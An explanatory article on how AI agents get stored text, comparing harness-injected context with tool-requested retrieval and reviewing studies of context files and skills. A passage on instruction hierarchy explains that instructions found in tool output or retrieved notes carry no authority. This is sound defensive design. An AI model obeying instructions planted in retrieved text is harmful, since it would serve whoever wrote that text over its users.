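# Automatic versus model-requested retrieval for AI agents

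## Who decides what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it work through a task in several steps, for example by reading files, searching the web or writing code. Most agents depend on text that the user did not type and the model did not learn in training, such as notes from earlier conversations, a company's documents, a software project's rules or web pages. In automatic injection, also called pre-emptive retrieval, the software adds this text to the model's input without the model requesting it. In model-requested retrieval, the model calls a search, memory or file-reading tool and receives the result. Many products use both.

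The harness is the software around the model. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and determines what text the model gets. The context is all the text the model gets for one call, and it has a maximum size. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work with, and it carries nothing over from one call to the next. "Memory" is therefore a slightly misleading word. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), uses it for any information that outlasts a single model call and that the agent can get at later, including saved conversations, instruction files and searchable archives. All of these are stored text, which has no effect on the model until something puts it back into a context.

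### One request, two routes

Suppose a user planning a dinner out mentions that she is allergic to tree nuts, and the harness saves a one-line note. Three months later, in a new conversation, she asks for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so the note should change the answer. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built an experiment from pairs like this one, each made up of a personal fact and a later request with no obvious connection to it.

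When an agent has to request its memories, the harness first calls the model with a context that contains the system prompt (general instructions from whoever built the product), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message, but not the allergy note. The model can then write the recipe, or it can output a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a memory search for "dietary restrictions". Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application, not the model, extracts the arguments, performs the operation, and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result. The note is now in the context, so the model can replace the almond flour with something safe or call another tool. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers, but the model still has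 to make the request.

With model-requested retrieval, if a user asks for a macaron recipe and the model writes it without searching first, no later step brings up a stored note about a tree nut allergy. The model must start a search before anything in its context indicates that there is something to find. The wording of the search also matters, since a query for "macarons" could easily miss a note about tree nuts.

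Requesting information also takes time. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model first requests a listing of its memory directory and gets back two file names with their sizes. It then opens the file of customer-service guidelines, which it has to choose by name alone. It answers on the third call, whereas it would have needed only one call without the memory tool.

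Developers can encourage or require a model to request retrieval. When the memory tool is switched on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes stricter controls. By default, the model chooses whether to call tools and how many to call, but a developer can require at least one call, force a call to a particular tool, or prohibit calls. If a developer forces a memory search on every request, the model still writes the query but cannot choose whether to search.

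With automatic retrieval, the harness selects some stored text and sends it with the request, so the agent needs only one call. If the selection includes the allergy note, the model can use what it knows about baking to connect the allergy to the macarons. The harness, rather than the model, then has the difficult task of picking out the note, and it must do so by a mechanical rule. Three such rules are in common use, and they behave so differently that results for one are weak evidence about the others.

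### Three kinds of automatic injection

**Standing context** is text included in every call, whatever the user asks. It may be a short profile of the user or a context file, which contains instructions that a coding agent's harness loads into every session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes one such file, CLAUDE.md, where programmers using the coding agent Claude Code write down build commands, conventions and the project's layout. Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines, because longer files take up more of the context and the model follows them less reliably. If a standing profile lists the user's allergy, the model sees it when the user asks for macarons, but also with every question about tax returns. Standing context can also be out of date. According to Anthropic's support pages, Claude Code does not re-read the file from disk at each turn, so an edit made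 mid-session may not take effect until the next session.

**Similarity retrieval** picks stored texts by how closely they match the current request, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers that a small neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The harness computes an embedding for each note when it saves the note, and for each request as it comes in. It then measures how close each note's embedding is to the request's, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. In top-*k* selection, the harness pastes the *k* nearest notes into the context. If *k* is five, it adds five notes even when none of them is relevant, unless the designer also sets a minimum score. It also leaves out the sixth-nearest note, even if that is the one the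 agent needs.

Li and colleagues write the procedure in two steps:

$$\hat{M} = \text{Retrieve}(M; q, \theta), \qquad a = \text{LLM}(q, \hat{M})$$

Here *M* is the set of stored memories, *q* the request, *θ* the search settings, *M̂* the memories that the search selects, and *a* the answer. Retrieve finishes before the language model starts, so the model can't use its knowledge that macarons contain almonds to help choose the memories. Similarity retrieval therefore relies on an assumption that Li and colleagues call the retrieval hypothesis, which is that if an answer depends on a memory, some score computed from the request will find that memory. This holds easily for the question "what am I allergic to?", but a request for macarons shares neither words nor topic with a memory about a tree nut allergy. A designer could make the assumption hold by running the full language model over every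 stored memory, but the purpose of the search is to avoid that much computation.

Similarity can also be measured by shared words. AAIF points out that embedding search may return something related but not the exact thing required, and that keyword search, alone or in combination, can do better on file names, version numbers and error codes. *Cross-Domain Findings*, an April 2026 survey of eight memory projects and seven agents, found no coding agent that used embedding search in its main working loop. The coding agents search the live files for matching text, and the model starts the search. The search method doesn't determine who starts the search, though, because a model can also call embedding search as a tool. When similarity retrieval is automatic, the harness runs the search on each request, usually with the user's message as the query. A model with a search tool writes the query itself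 and can try another if the results are poor.

**Trigger-based injection** fires on a fixed condition. In Claude Code, a developer can attach a path pattern to a file of rules, covering, for example, all the TypeScript files in one folder. When the model reads a matching file, the harness automatically adds the rules. Because the condition is exact, the developer can predict when the rules will load, which is hard to do with embeddings. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary (compaction). It then reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, but it reloads rules tied to a path only when the model next reads a matching file.

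With automatic retrieval, someone has to choose the trigger condition in advance. This is easy for a file path but much harder for conversation. A harness that injects dietary notes whenever a message contains the word "recipe" would catch a request for a macaron recipe but miss a user who asks what to bake for a colleague's birthday.

### An index in the context, the full text on request

A mixed design combines the two routes. The harness injects an index, a short list of what is available and where, and the model can then fetch the full text. Claude Code's automatic memory works this way. The agent keeps its notes in separate files, and a file named MEMORY.md lists them, one line for each. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that list, whichever limit comes first, at the start of every conversation. The notes stay on disk until the model opens them with its ordinary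 file tools. Skills, which are packaged instructions and documents for a particular kind of task, also load on demand, when the user invokes one or the model judges it relevant.

An index fixes the worst problem with pure model-requested retrieval, which is that the model has to search without any sign that there is something to find. How much it helps depends on how the entries are worded. "Tree-nut allergy; details in health.md" already contains the fact the model needs for the macaron request, so it may never need to open the file. If the entry is "Health notes: health.md", the model has to open the file to learn about the allergy, and it might not. The index also has to stay short, and Claude Code leaves any entry beyond the limit out of the next session's context.

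Any model with tools has a milder version of this. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, where they count against the context limit and the developer pays for them as input. Even an agent that must request everything else it reads always has some context describing what it can request.

*Cross-Domain Findings* reports that the dominant approach among the systems it covered is to load the important information and let the model fetch the rest. It argues that loading everything does not scale and that leaving everything to the model risks missing information.

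### Four outcomes

A good answer to a request either needs a given stored text or doesn't, and the text is either in the context or not. That gives four cases, shown below for the allergy note.

| | Note in the context | Note not in the context |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer needs it** (macarons) | The model can adapt the recipe | The user gets almond flour |
| **The answer does not need it** (tax return) | The note takes up space and may colour the answer | Nothing is lost |

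The two errors differ in how easy they are to notice. A macaron recipe written without the note still looks like a good recipe. An irrelevant note in the context costs a little money on each call and often does no visible harm, though it can lead to over-personalization, where stored facts about a user shape unrelated answers. The top-left cell is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

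Each design leans towards its own mistakes.

| Design | What brings the text in | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Standing context | Its place in a profile or context file | Irrelevant text in every call; facts that nobody put in the file are missing |
| Similarity retrieval | A close match with the request | Misses text that is relevant but worded differently; fills its *k* places regardless |
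| Trigger-based injection | A condition that the designer set | Misses every case the designer did not foresee |
| Model-requested retrieval | A tool call | Under-searching, where the model does not call a tool that would have helped; over-searching, where it calls one that cannot |
| Index plus fetching | An index entry, then a tool call | Unopened files; entries too vague to act on |

Searching too often slows the agent, since each tool call adds at least one round trip, and brings in text that the answer did not need. A model can also search at the right moment with a bad query, which affects the answer in the same way as not searching. The better design for a given job depends on how often each error occurs there and how much harm it does.

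### Where the text goes

After selecting the text, a harness also has to choose where to put it, because a context is a list of messages, each labelled with its source. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, lists five of these labels, called roles: system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, user messages, assistant messages (the model's own output) and tool messages (the output of programs) (OpenAI, 2025). A harness can place a memory or a document in the system prompt, a user message or a tool result.

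The label matters because developers train models to rank instructions by where they come from. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system's designer trusts the source. When two instructions conflict, the one with more privilege should win. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the sources, from most to least privileged, as system, user, conversation history and tool. OpenAI's version gives tool output no authority by default, so the model should treat instructions found there as information and not act on them. The same applies to quoted text in any message. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* keeps this ranking central. Some of the effect would probably arise without deliberate effort, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues, because the model nearly always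 obeys the system prompt in ordinary training conversations, and a model that absorbs those patterns learns to trust system and user text more than tool text.

Where a note appears may not matter much if it only states a fact, such as a user's nut allergy, because a model can use facts from a tool result. Placement matters more when the note contains an instruction. "Never suggest recipes with nuts" has the authority of a product rule when it is in the system prompt, but it is only retrieved data when it is in a tool result.

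By default, text that the model requests comes back as tool output, which ranks lowest in authority. Automatically injected text goes wherever the harness's author puts it, which is often higher in the ranking. For instance, CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message directly after the system prompt, and Anthropic offers a separate option for putting instructions in the system prompt itself. OpenAI describes the user role as covering end users' input and also as a catch-all for data, so the model can mistake a document that the harness pastes there for the user's own words. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in a specially marked block or, failing that, in a structured format such as JSON or XML.

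Users can also delegate authority to the material an agent reads. A user who asks a coding agent for a new feature presumably wants it to follow the project's AGENTS.md file, even if the model reads that file through a tool. The Model Spec allows for this and tells the model to weigh how much the user is likely to know about and control the source, so instructions on a random web page don't get the same authority.

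Saved memories fit this scheme badly, since none of the five roles is meant for them. One note may record what the user said, another what the model inferred, and a third something from a web page that the agent once read. A harness that pastes all three into the system prompt gives them equal authority. AAIF warns against this because neither a retrieved page nor a note extracted from it should gain the authority of an approved instruction just by being stored. More levels of privilege would help, but *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* notes that models learn fewer than five in training and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. The effect of placement on the quality of everyday work is also largely unmeasured. None of the agents in *Cross-Domain Findings* had run a controlled comparison of the same rules in the system prompt and in a user message.

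## Documentation and instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent often works on a project whose rules it has never seen, using libraries that may have changed since its model was trained. Developers supply the missing information mainly through context files and skills. AGENTS.md has become the common name for a context file. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

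Three tests of context files from 2026 seem to disagree. In January the web company Vercel reported that text in AGENTS.md raised its agent's success rate from 53% to 100%. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain and a rise in cost of about 20%. In July, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable difference between always-on text, text on request and no text. All three tested automatic injection only as standing context, not as similarity retrieval or trigger-based injection.

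### Vercel's test of new interfaces

Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites. Version 16 introduced programming interfaces that were missing from the models' training data, so agents guessed at them or used older ones. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes how Vercel wrote tasks that depended on the new interfaces and ran them in four configurations. Vercel checked whether the code compiled (build), passed an automatic check for likely mistakes (lint) and behaved correctly (test).

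| What the agent had | Overall pass rate | Build | Lint | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| A documentation skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent could load the right version of the documentation with one call to the skill, but it did not make that call in 56% of cases, and its pass rate was no better than with no documentation. Vercel then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project and then invoke the skill before writing code. With that line, the agent invoked the skill in more than 95% of cases, and its pass rate rose to 79%.

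The wording of that line mattered. When Vercel wrote that the agent "MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. On one task it wrote the web page correctly but missed a change to the configuration file that the new feature required. When Vercel instead told it to explore the project first, it got both right.

For the last configuration, Vercel replaced the skill with an 8 KB index in AGENTS.md that lists the documentation's directories and the files in each. The documents stay on disk until the agent opens them. This configuration, which scored 100%, therefore combined automatic and model-requested retrieval and did not test pasting the documentation itself into the context.

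Vercel's main explanation, that an agent with the index has no decision to make because the information is already there, is only partly right. The agent no longer needs to decide whether to load a skill, but it must still decide to open a file. The index also came with an instruction that the skill configurations lacked: "Prefer retrieval-led reasoning over pre-training-led reasoning for any Next.js tasks." The last 21 points could come from seeing what documentation existed, being able to reach it with ordinary file tools, or being told to prefer retrieval over memory, and the four configurations cannot separate these effects. Vercel's first version of the injected text was about 40 KB, and cutting it to 8 KB did not lower the score.

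Vercel was testing its own framework on its own tasks. It also rewrote the tasks, because the early ones had ambiguous prompts and covered interfaces that the model already knew. The changes were sensible, but they left nearly every task dependent on information the model lacked, which is the most favourable case for any kind of documentation. The test was also small. All the percentages in the table are consistent with a suite of 19 tasks, which would make the gap between 79% and 100% four tasks and the gap between 53% and 100% nine. The larger gap is unlikely to be luck, but the smaller one could easily shrink in a repeat.

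### How often agents open a skill

An agent has to judge whether a skill is relevant from its name and a short description. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) note in *Skill Roulette* that if a job needs four skills and the agent independently opens each with a probability of 0.6, it opens all four only about 13% of the time. They have registered a plan for 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses, but have not yet reported results. The trials will vary the wording of the descriptions, the number of competing skills and the strength of any instruction to use them.

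Later measurements suggest that the strongest models miss skills less often than the 56% in Vercel's test. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 177 tasks with 79 real skills and recorded whether the agent opened the relevant one. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on about 97% of tasks, while three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, did so on only about a third. The harness also had a large effect. Kimi K2.6 opened the skill on 34% of tasks in Claude Code and 71% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Opus 4.7 opened it on 97% in Claude Code and 84% in Codex.

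How often agents open skills also depends on the tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks with expert-written skills. Agents opened a skill in between 46% and 99% of trials. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did so in 68%, well below the rate Han and colleagues measured for the same pair. Any single figure for how often agents use skills is unlikely to hold outside the test that produced it.

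Agents can also fail after opening a skill. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened one in 99% of the *SkillsBench* trials and still failed a third of the time. Han and colleagues scored how much of the prescribed procedure agents carried out after opening a skill, and no combination of model and harness got above 64%. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) argues that a run may fail because the agent misjudges when and how to apply a skill, even when the skill's content is good.

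Failing to open a skill hurts an agent's performance only if the task requires that skill. *mimeo* (2026) tested profiles of four well-known computer scientists, compiled from public material, first as always-on text and then as skills. Agents opened the skill in 5 of 16 runs, yet the coverage score was 0.979 with skills and 0.957 with always-on text. There were few runs, but the most likely explanation is that the agents could do these tasks without the profiles.

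### Wix's comparison of skills and documentation

Vercel compared two ways of leading an agent to the same documentation, while the website company Wix tested whether a skill is better than the documentation it condenses. Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* covers two kinds of task, building extensions with Wix's command-line tools and writing scripts for its web interfaces, with each task run three times in each condition. Some agents fetched Wix's ordinary documentation from the web, some fetched a corrected version, and some had only the skills or Wix's tool server with its packaged skills. Every condition relied on model-requested retrieval, so the test can help show what material agents should retrieve, but not whether retrieval should be automatic.

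Correcting the documentation helped the most. On the command-line tasks, completion rose from 67% to 87% after Wix added a missing method call to a code sample, made field names consistent and spelled out an installation step that agents kept missing. The corrected documentation outperformed the skills, 85% to 78%. On the scripting tasks, both reached 80%, but agents were 31% faster with the documentation and used 29% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) with the skills.

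Small errors explained most of the skills' disadvantage. One skill told agents to build a component with a popular library, although the project's starting files used Wix's own. The agent built it, discovered the mismatch and started again, using 94% more tokens than an agent with the documentation. Another skill's code samples were missing one export declaration, which increased token use by 39%. Accurate skills reduced token use by 30 to 50%. Wix also noticed that agents with a skill followed it closely and were less likely to find a simpler solution themselves.

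These results deserve some caution, because the team that ran the test also writes Wix's documentation. The completion figures also appear to rest on the agents' own reports, since Wix asked each agent after its run whether it had finished the task. The findings about errors in the skills are easier to trust because the errors are specific and have an obvious cause. Anyone who copies facts from documentation into a skill or a context file has a second copy to keep up to date.

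### Context files in real projects

Documentation for a new interface contains information that was not in the model's training data. Most context files instead describe the project's layout, its conventions, and how to build and test it, much of which an agent could work out from the project's other files. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether context files help agents solve real programming tasks.

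They used two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark of 300 tasks built from bug reports in 11 popular Python projects, none of which had a context file. The second was their own, CTXBench, with 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written one. They built each CTXBench task from a change that the project had already accepted. A model wrote a detailed description of the problem, along with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. They reviewed the tests by hand and corrected 25. Each of four agents then attempted every task once with no context file, once with a file written by the agent's own model, and, on CTXBench, once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests. The CTXBench success rates were as follows.

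| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so most differences within a row are too small to interpret. On average, the model-written files lowered success by 2 points on CTXBench and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, but neither change was statistically significant. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The developers' files did better than the model-written ones by about 4 points (p = 0.038).

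The effect on cost was much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%. The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more, and GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a model-written file. Following the instructions took extra work that seldom changed the outcome.

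Project overviews were the least useful part of context files, though two-thirds of the developers' files had one. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. Context files did not meaningfully reduce this count for any agent. They increased it for GPT-5.1 mini, which searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already put it in the context.

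Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They ran Codex on 124 accepted changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median run time fell by 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output fell by 16.6%, from 2,925 tokens to 2,440.

These savings are compatible with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. Output is a small share of the tokens an agent uses, because each call resends the growing context as input, and the median total token count in the study by Lulla and colleagues rose by 1.3%. That study also covered only small changes, of at most 100 lines in at most five files, in projects whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. More importantly, Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct. They checked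 50 outputs only to confirm that the agents had made a real attempt, so it is unclear whether the faster runs were as good as the slower ones.

### Khatri's comparison of delivery methods

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether a context file helps, but not other ways of delivering the same text. Khatri compared three conditions: no context, the full AGENTS.md in front of the model in every session, and a set of wiki files that the agent could read on request, with a hint in the prompt that they existed. The on-demand condition is another mixed design, though its hint is much less detailed than Vercel's index. Khatri used 17 tasks from three Python projects and ran each three times per condition. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted all 17, for a total of 288 scored runs. A run passed if its code passed the tests that came with the original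 change, which the agents never saw.

| Agent | No context | Always-on | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 55.6% (25 of 45) |
| Codex | 58.8% (30 of 51) | 56.9% (29 of 51) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

For two of the three projects in Khatri's comparison, the always-on and on-demand conditions differed in what the agent could read as well as in how it got the text. For these two, Khatri used a broader, automatically generated wiki, about 10 times as long as AGENTS.md in one case and 18 times in the other. For the third, a compiler called opshin, the wiki held the same text as AGENTS.md. Khatri argues that the extra material could only have favoured the on-demand condition. That seems too strong, because a longer wiki also gives an agent more irrelevant pages to read.

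The study could not have detected a modest effect either. In Khatri's simulations, it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take between 120 and 200 tasks. Running each task more often would help little, because agents always passed or always failed most tasks, whatever they had in their context. A change in delivery could affect only the few borderline tasks, and these differed between agents. Six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for one agent but always passed or always failed by the other.

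These results suggest that delivery made no very large difference here, though a smaller effect is possible. Gloaguen and colleagues, with 138 and 300 tasks and four agents, provide the stronger evidence that ordinary context files do little for correctness. A gain as large as the 47 points in Vercel's test would probably have been visible in either study.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because they tested different families of agents, whose borderline tasks differ. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex and Qwen Code alongside Claude Code. The simpler reason is that Gloaguen and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents solved and the cost in dollars, while Lulla and colleagues measured how long agents took on short tasks.

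Context did change how an agent worked on one project. The AGENTS.md file for opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the file always in its context, and 1.67 times when it could request the same text. The average run took 2,689 seconds without the file, 2,066 with it always in context, and 2,032 with it available on request. Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the data for one. The counts come from four tasks, one of which went the other way, and Codex showed no change in running time. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent can't learn from reading code that a test suite is slow, and it can act on that fact once it knows.

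Opshin is also the only project where both methods delivered the same text, and the on-demand version did at least as well as the injected one.

### Missing facts and missing skill

The results are consistent if injected text helps when an agent lacks a fact it needs, but does little when the agent has the facts and misuses them. Vercel chose tasks that required interfaces the model had never seen. Gloaguen et al. and Khatri used ordinary changes to existing projects, where an agent can read most of what it needs in the code.

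Khatri's analysis of near misses, meaning runs that failed only a few tests, supports the second half of the explanation. On one opshin task, the agent had to reject certain arguments for an old version of the language. It learned the rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. On another, it built a complete optimisation step that contained a subtle bug. On a task for a cloud-services library, it refreshed expired login tokens after a failure, when the task required refreshing them beforehand. Khatri reran the two near misses that most resembled convention problems, in all three conditions with both agents, for a total of 36 runs. The context file did not turn a consistent failure into a pass for either agent. Two tasks are a small sample, but they are the ones where a missing convention was most likely to have caused the failure.

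Gloaguen and colleagues tested the first half more directly. After generating the context files, they deleted the project's other documentation, including its examples, so that the context file was the only written documentation left when the agents began work. The model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average for the three agents tested, and did better than the developers' files. The same kind of text had been useless when the agents could find its contents elsewhere. The gain is small, presumably because the agents could still learn most of what the deleted documents explained from the code.

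*SkillsBench* covers a wider range of work, and its results show that "fact" has to include knowing the right procedure. Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to training, which teaches models a lot about programming and less about specialist workflows. In one task, agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from river data. Without a skill, they improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the distribution US government hydrologists use and the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents opened these skills themselves, so the benefit came from the content and did not depend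 on automatic injection.

By the same explanation, a model should gain little from instructions it writes for itself, since it can only write down what it already knows or can find. Model-written context files did broadly give little benefit. In *SkillsBench*, agents that first wrote their own skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills. Missing knowledge was not the only cause, because many agents never opened the skills they had written, and some spent time writing that they needed for the task. In one case, though, an agent wrote a skill that required converting from millimetres, which was wrong for the data, and both runs that used it gave a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand.

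Text can also make an agent perform worse. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which began with 98 public programming skills, found that the few useful ones supplied steps the agent would otherwise have skipped, with gains of up to 17.7 points. Harmful ones led the agent to copy their templates against the task's explicit instructions, with losses of up to 17 points. In some *SkillsBench* tasks, a generic recipe displaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own. Delivering the text more reliably would make these cases worse, because a bad skill does no harm if the agent never opens it.

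Whether a task fails because the agent lacks facts or because it lacks skill also depends on the model. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind another web framework, examined failed runs on its own tasks. When GPT-5.6 models failed, they had found the right files nearly 80% of the time but repaired them incorrectly. Claude Fable 5 touched the right files in only a quarter of its failures. A project guide might not help Fable 5 find them, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews did not bring earlier agents to the right files any sooner. Each model failed only a handful of times, and the Rails team calls the pattern a hint.

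### Newer models

If Vercel's gain came from a gap in the model's knowledge, it should shrink as models improve. The Next.js project publishes a running evaluation that allows a rough check by scoring each agent on Next.js tasks with and without an AGENTS.md that points to the bundled documentation. These rows are from the results as of November 2026.

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
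|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (April) | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April) | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100% |

Of the 16 current agents, five score 100% and one scores 96% with or without the file, while the other ten still do better with it. The benefit has largely disappeared for the strongest models on these tasks. The reason is unclear from the table. Newer models may have learned about Next.js 16 in training or become better at looking for documentation without a prompt.

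A task counts as passed if any one of four attempts succeeds, so an agent that finds the right document only occasionally can still get full marks. Tasks that Next.js added after a model's last run count as failures for that model, which lowers older models' scores in both columns, but the gap between the columns is still informative. A model at 100% has no room to improve, so harder tasks or a newer version of the framework might bring the gap back.

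Next.js still injects text, but it has replaced the 8 KB index of files with a few sentences and a location. In March 2026, Next.js (2026) announced that its tool for starting a project would create an AGENTS.md by default, and gave Vercel's test as the reason. From version 16.3, the development server adds a short block to the file whenever it detects a coding agent. The block, headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know", warns that interfaces may differ from the model's training data and instructs the agent to read the relevant guide in a named folder before writing any code. This design tells the agent that its knowledge is out of date, which it can't learn by introspection, and leaves it to find the rest.

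Next.js withdrew the skills that had taught agents about the framework, because the bundled documentation now covers that material. It kept skills for multi-step procedures, such as moving an application to a new caching system one feature at a time. A user can ask for one of these by name, so the agent doesn't have to notice that it applies.

An agent does not need to choose among rules that apply to every task, however. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tested sets of working rules intended to make agents less wasteful. The researchers wrote the rules as skills but put the complete set in the system prompt, because every rule applied to every coding task.

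## Working notes delivered by a program

Rules that apply to every task can stay in the system prompt, but much of what an agent learns on a job matters only at one moment. For example, an agent might discover that a website's catch-all route, which handles any address that no other rule covers, must stay last in its file. That fact is useful only when an agent edits the file, because it prevents a bug. Working notes hold such facts, along with decisions and the state of unfinished work. They must be stored outside the context to survive a new session or a compaction.

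A stored note still has to get back into the context at the right time. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) compared having the model retrieve notes with having the harness inject them when a trigger fires. Claude Code uses the same kind of injection for rules tied to a file path, but a programmer writes those rules in advance, whereas Saha's triggers are attached to notes that an agent can write as it works.

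### Notes that carry their own conditions

Saha built the system into Vectr, an open-source program that indexes a codebase and stores notes about it. Each note has one or more triggers, and a trigger can combine five kinds of condition:

- the agent touches a file whose path matches a pattern;
- the agent refers to a particular function or other named piece of code;
- the agent's current activity is similar enough to the note;
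- an event occurs, such as the start of a session, a new user message, an imminent edit or a compaction;
- a time condition holds, such as "not before" a given moment.

The program delivers a note when every condition in at least one of its triggers holds. A note without a trigger gets a default that depends on its type. Standing instructions, for example, load at the start of a session and again after each compaction.

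The harness checks the conditions without asking the model whether a note seems relevant. When a trigger tied to a specific cue fires, the harness injects the full note. Otherwise it injects a one-line index entry, within a fixed budget, and the model can request the rest. The harness keeps a record of what it has delivered so it doesn't repeat a note in the same session. It clears that record at each compaction, because the new context may no longer contain those notes. If the file that a note refers to has changed since the note was written, the harness adds a warning. It also labels each note as written by an AI session and not endorsed by a human, which should discourage the model from treating it as an instruction. The harness logs every check, so a developer can see why a note did or did not appear.

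In *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026) use a language model to write the conditions for delivering a note. When their system, MemSidecar, saves a note such as "run unit tests before deploying this project", the model also writes a small trigger function that recognises a deployment command. The harness runs the function before each tool call and, if it matches, shows the agent the note in time to change course. In a second mode, the agent requests its memories as usual, while a separate agent predicts the requests and fetches the results early. On the MCP-Persona benchmark, the triggers scored 41.23% and the predicted requests 44.34%, so automatic delivery was no more accurate than requests that a second agent had prepared for.

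### Four notes about Apache Camel

Saha's main test used Apache Camel, a large open-source project for connecting software systems. Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, had to add a reverse-order option to the component that puts messages in sequence. The store held four notes that an earlier session could plausibly have left, such as where the relevant code was, but none gave steps of the solution. One note was a warning tied to the file that contained an important check. In two runs, Claude Code's hooks delivered the notes. In a third, a proxy added them to the requests sent to the model. In a fourth, the agent had tools for reading the notes and instructions that described them, but nothing delivered the notes automatically.

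| Delivery | Turns | Cost (US dollars) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks, first run | 95 | 5.22 | 1,454 |
| Hooks, second run | 102 | 6.09 | 1,187 |
| Proxy | 106 | 6.57 | 1,629 |
| On request | 114 | 6.23 | 1,297 |

The agent that had to request the notes made no memory calls in 114 turns. In both hook runs, the agent received an index of notes at the start, but the budget had room for only three of the four. In the first of these runs, the agent opened those three notes with its first three tool calls. The warning arrived when the agent first touched the file, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. In the 40 trigger checks logged in one run and the 35 in the other, no note appeared when it should not have. Agents used the memory tools more once notes had arrived. One agent replaced the warning after its own work had made the warning obsolete.

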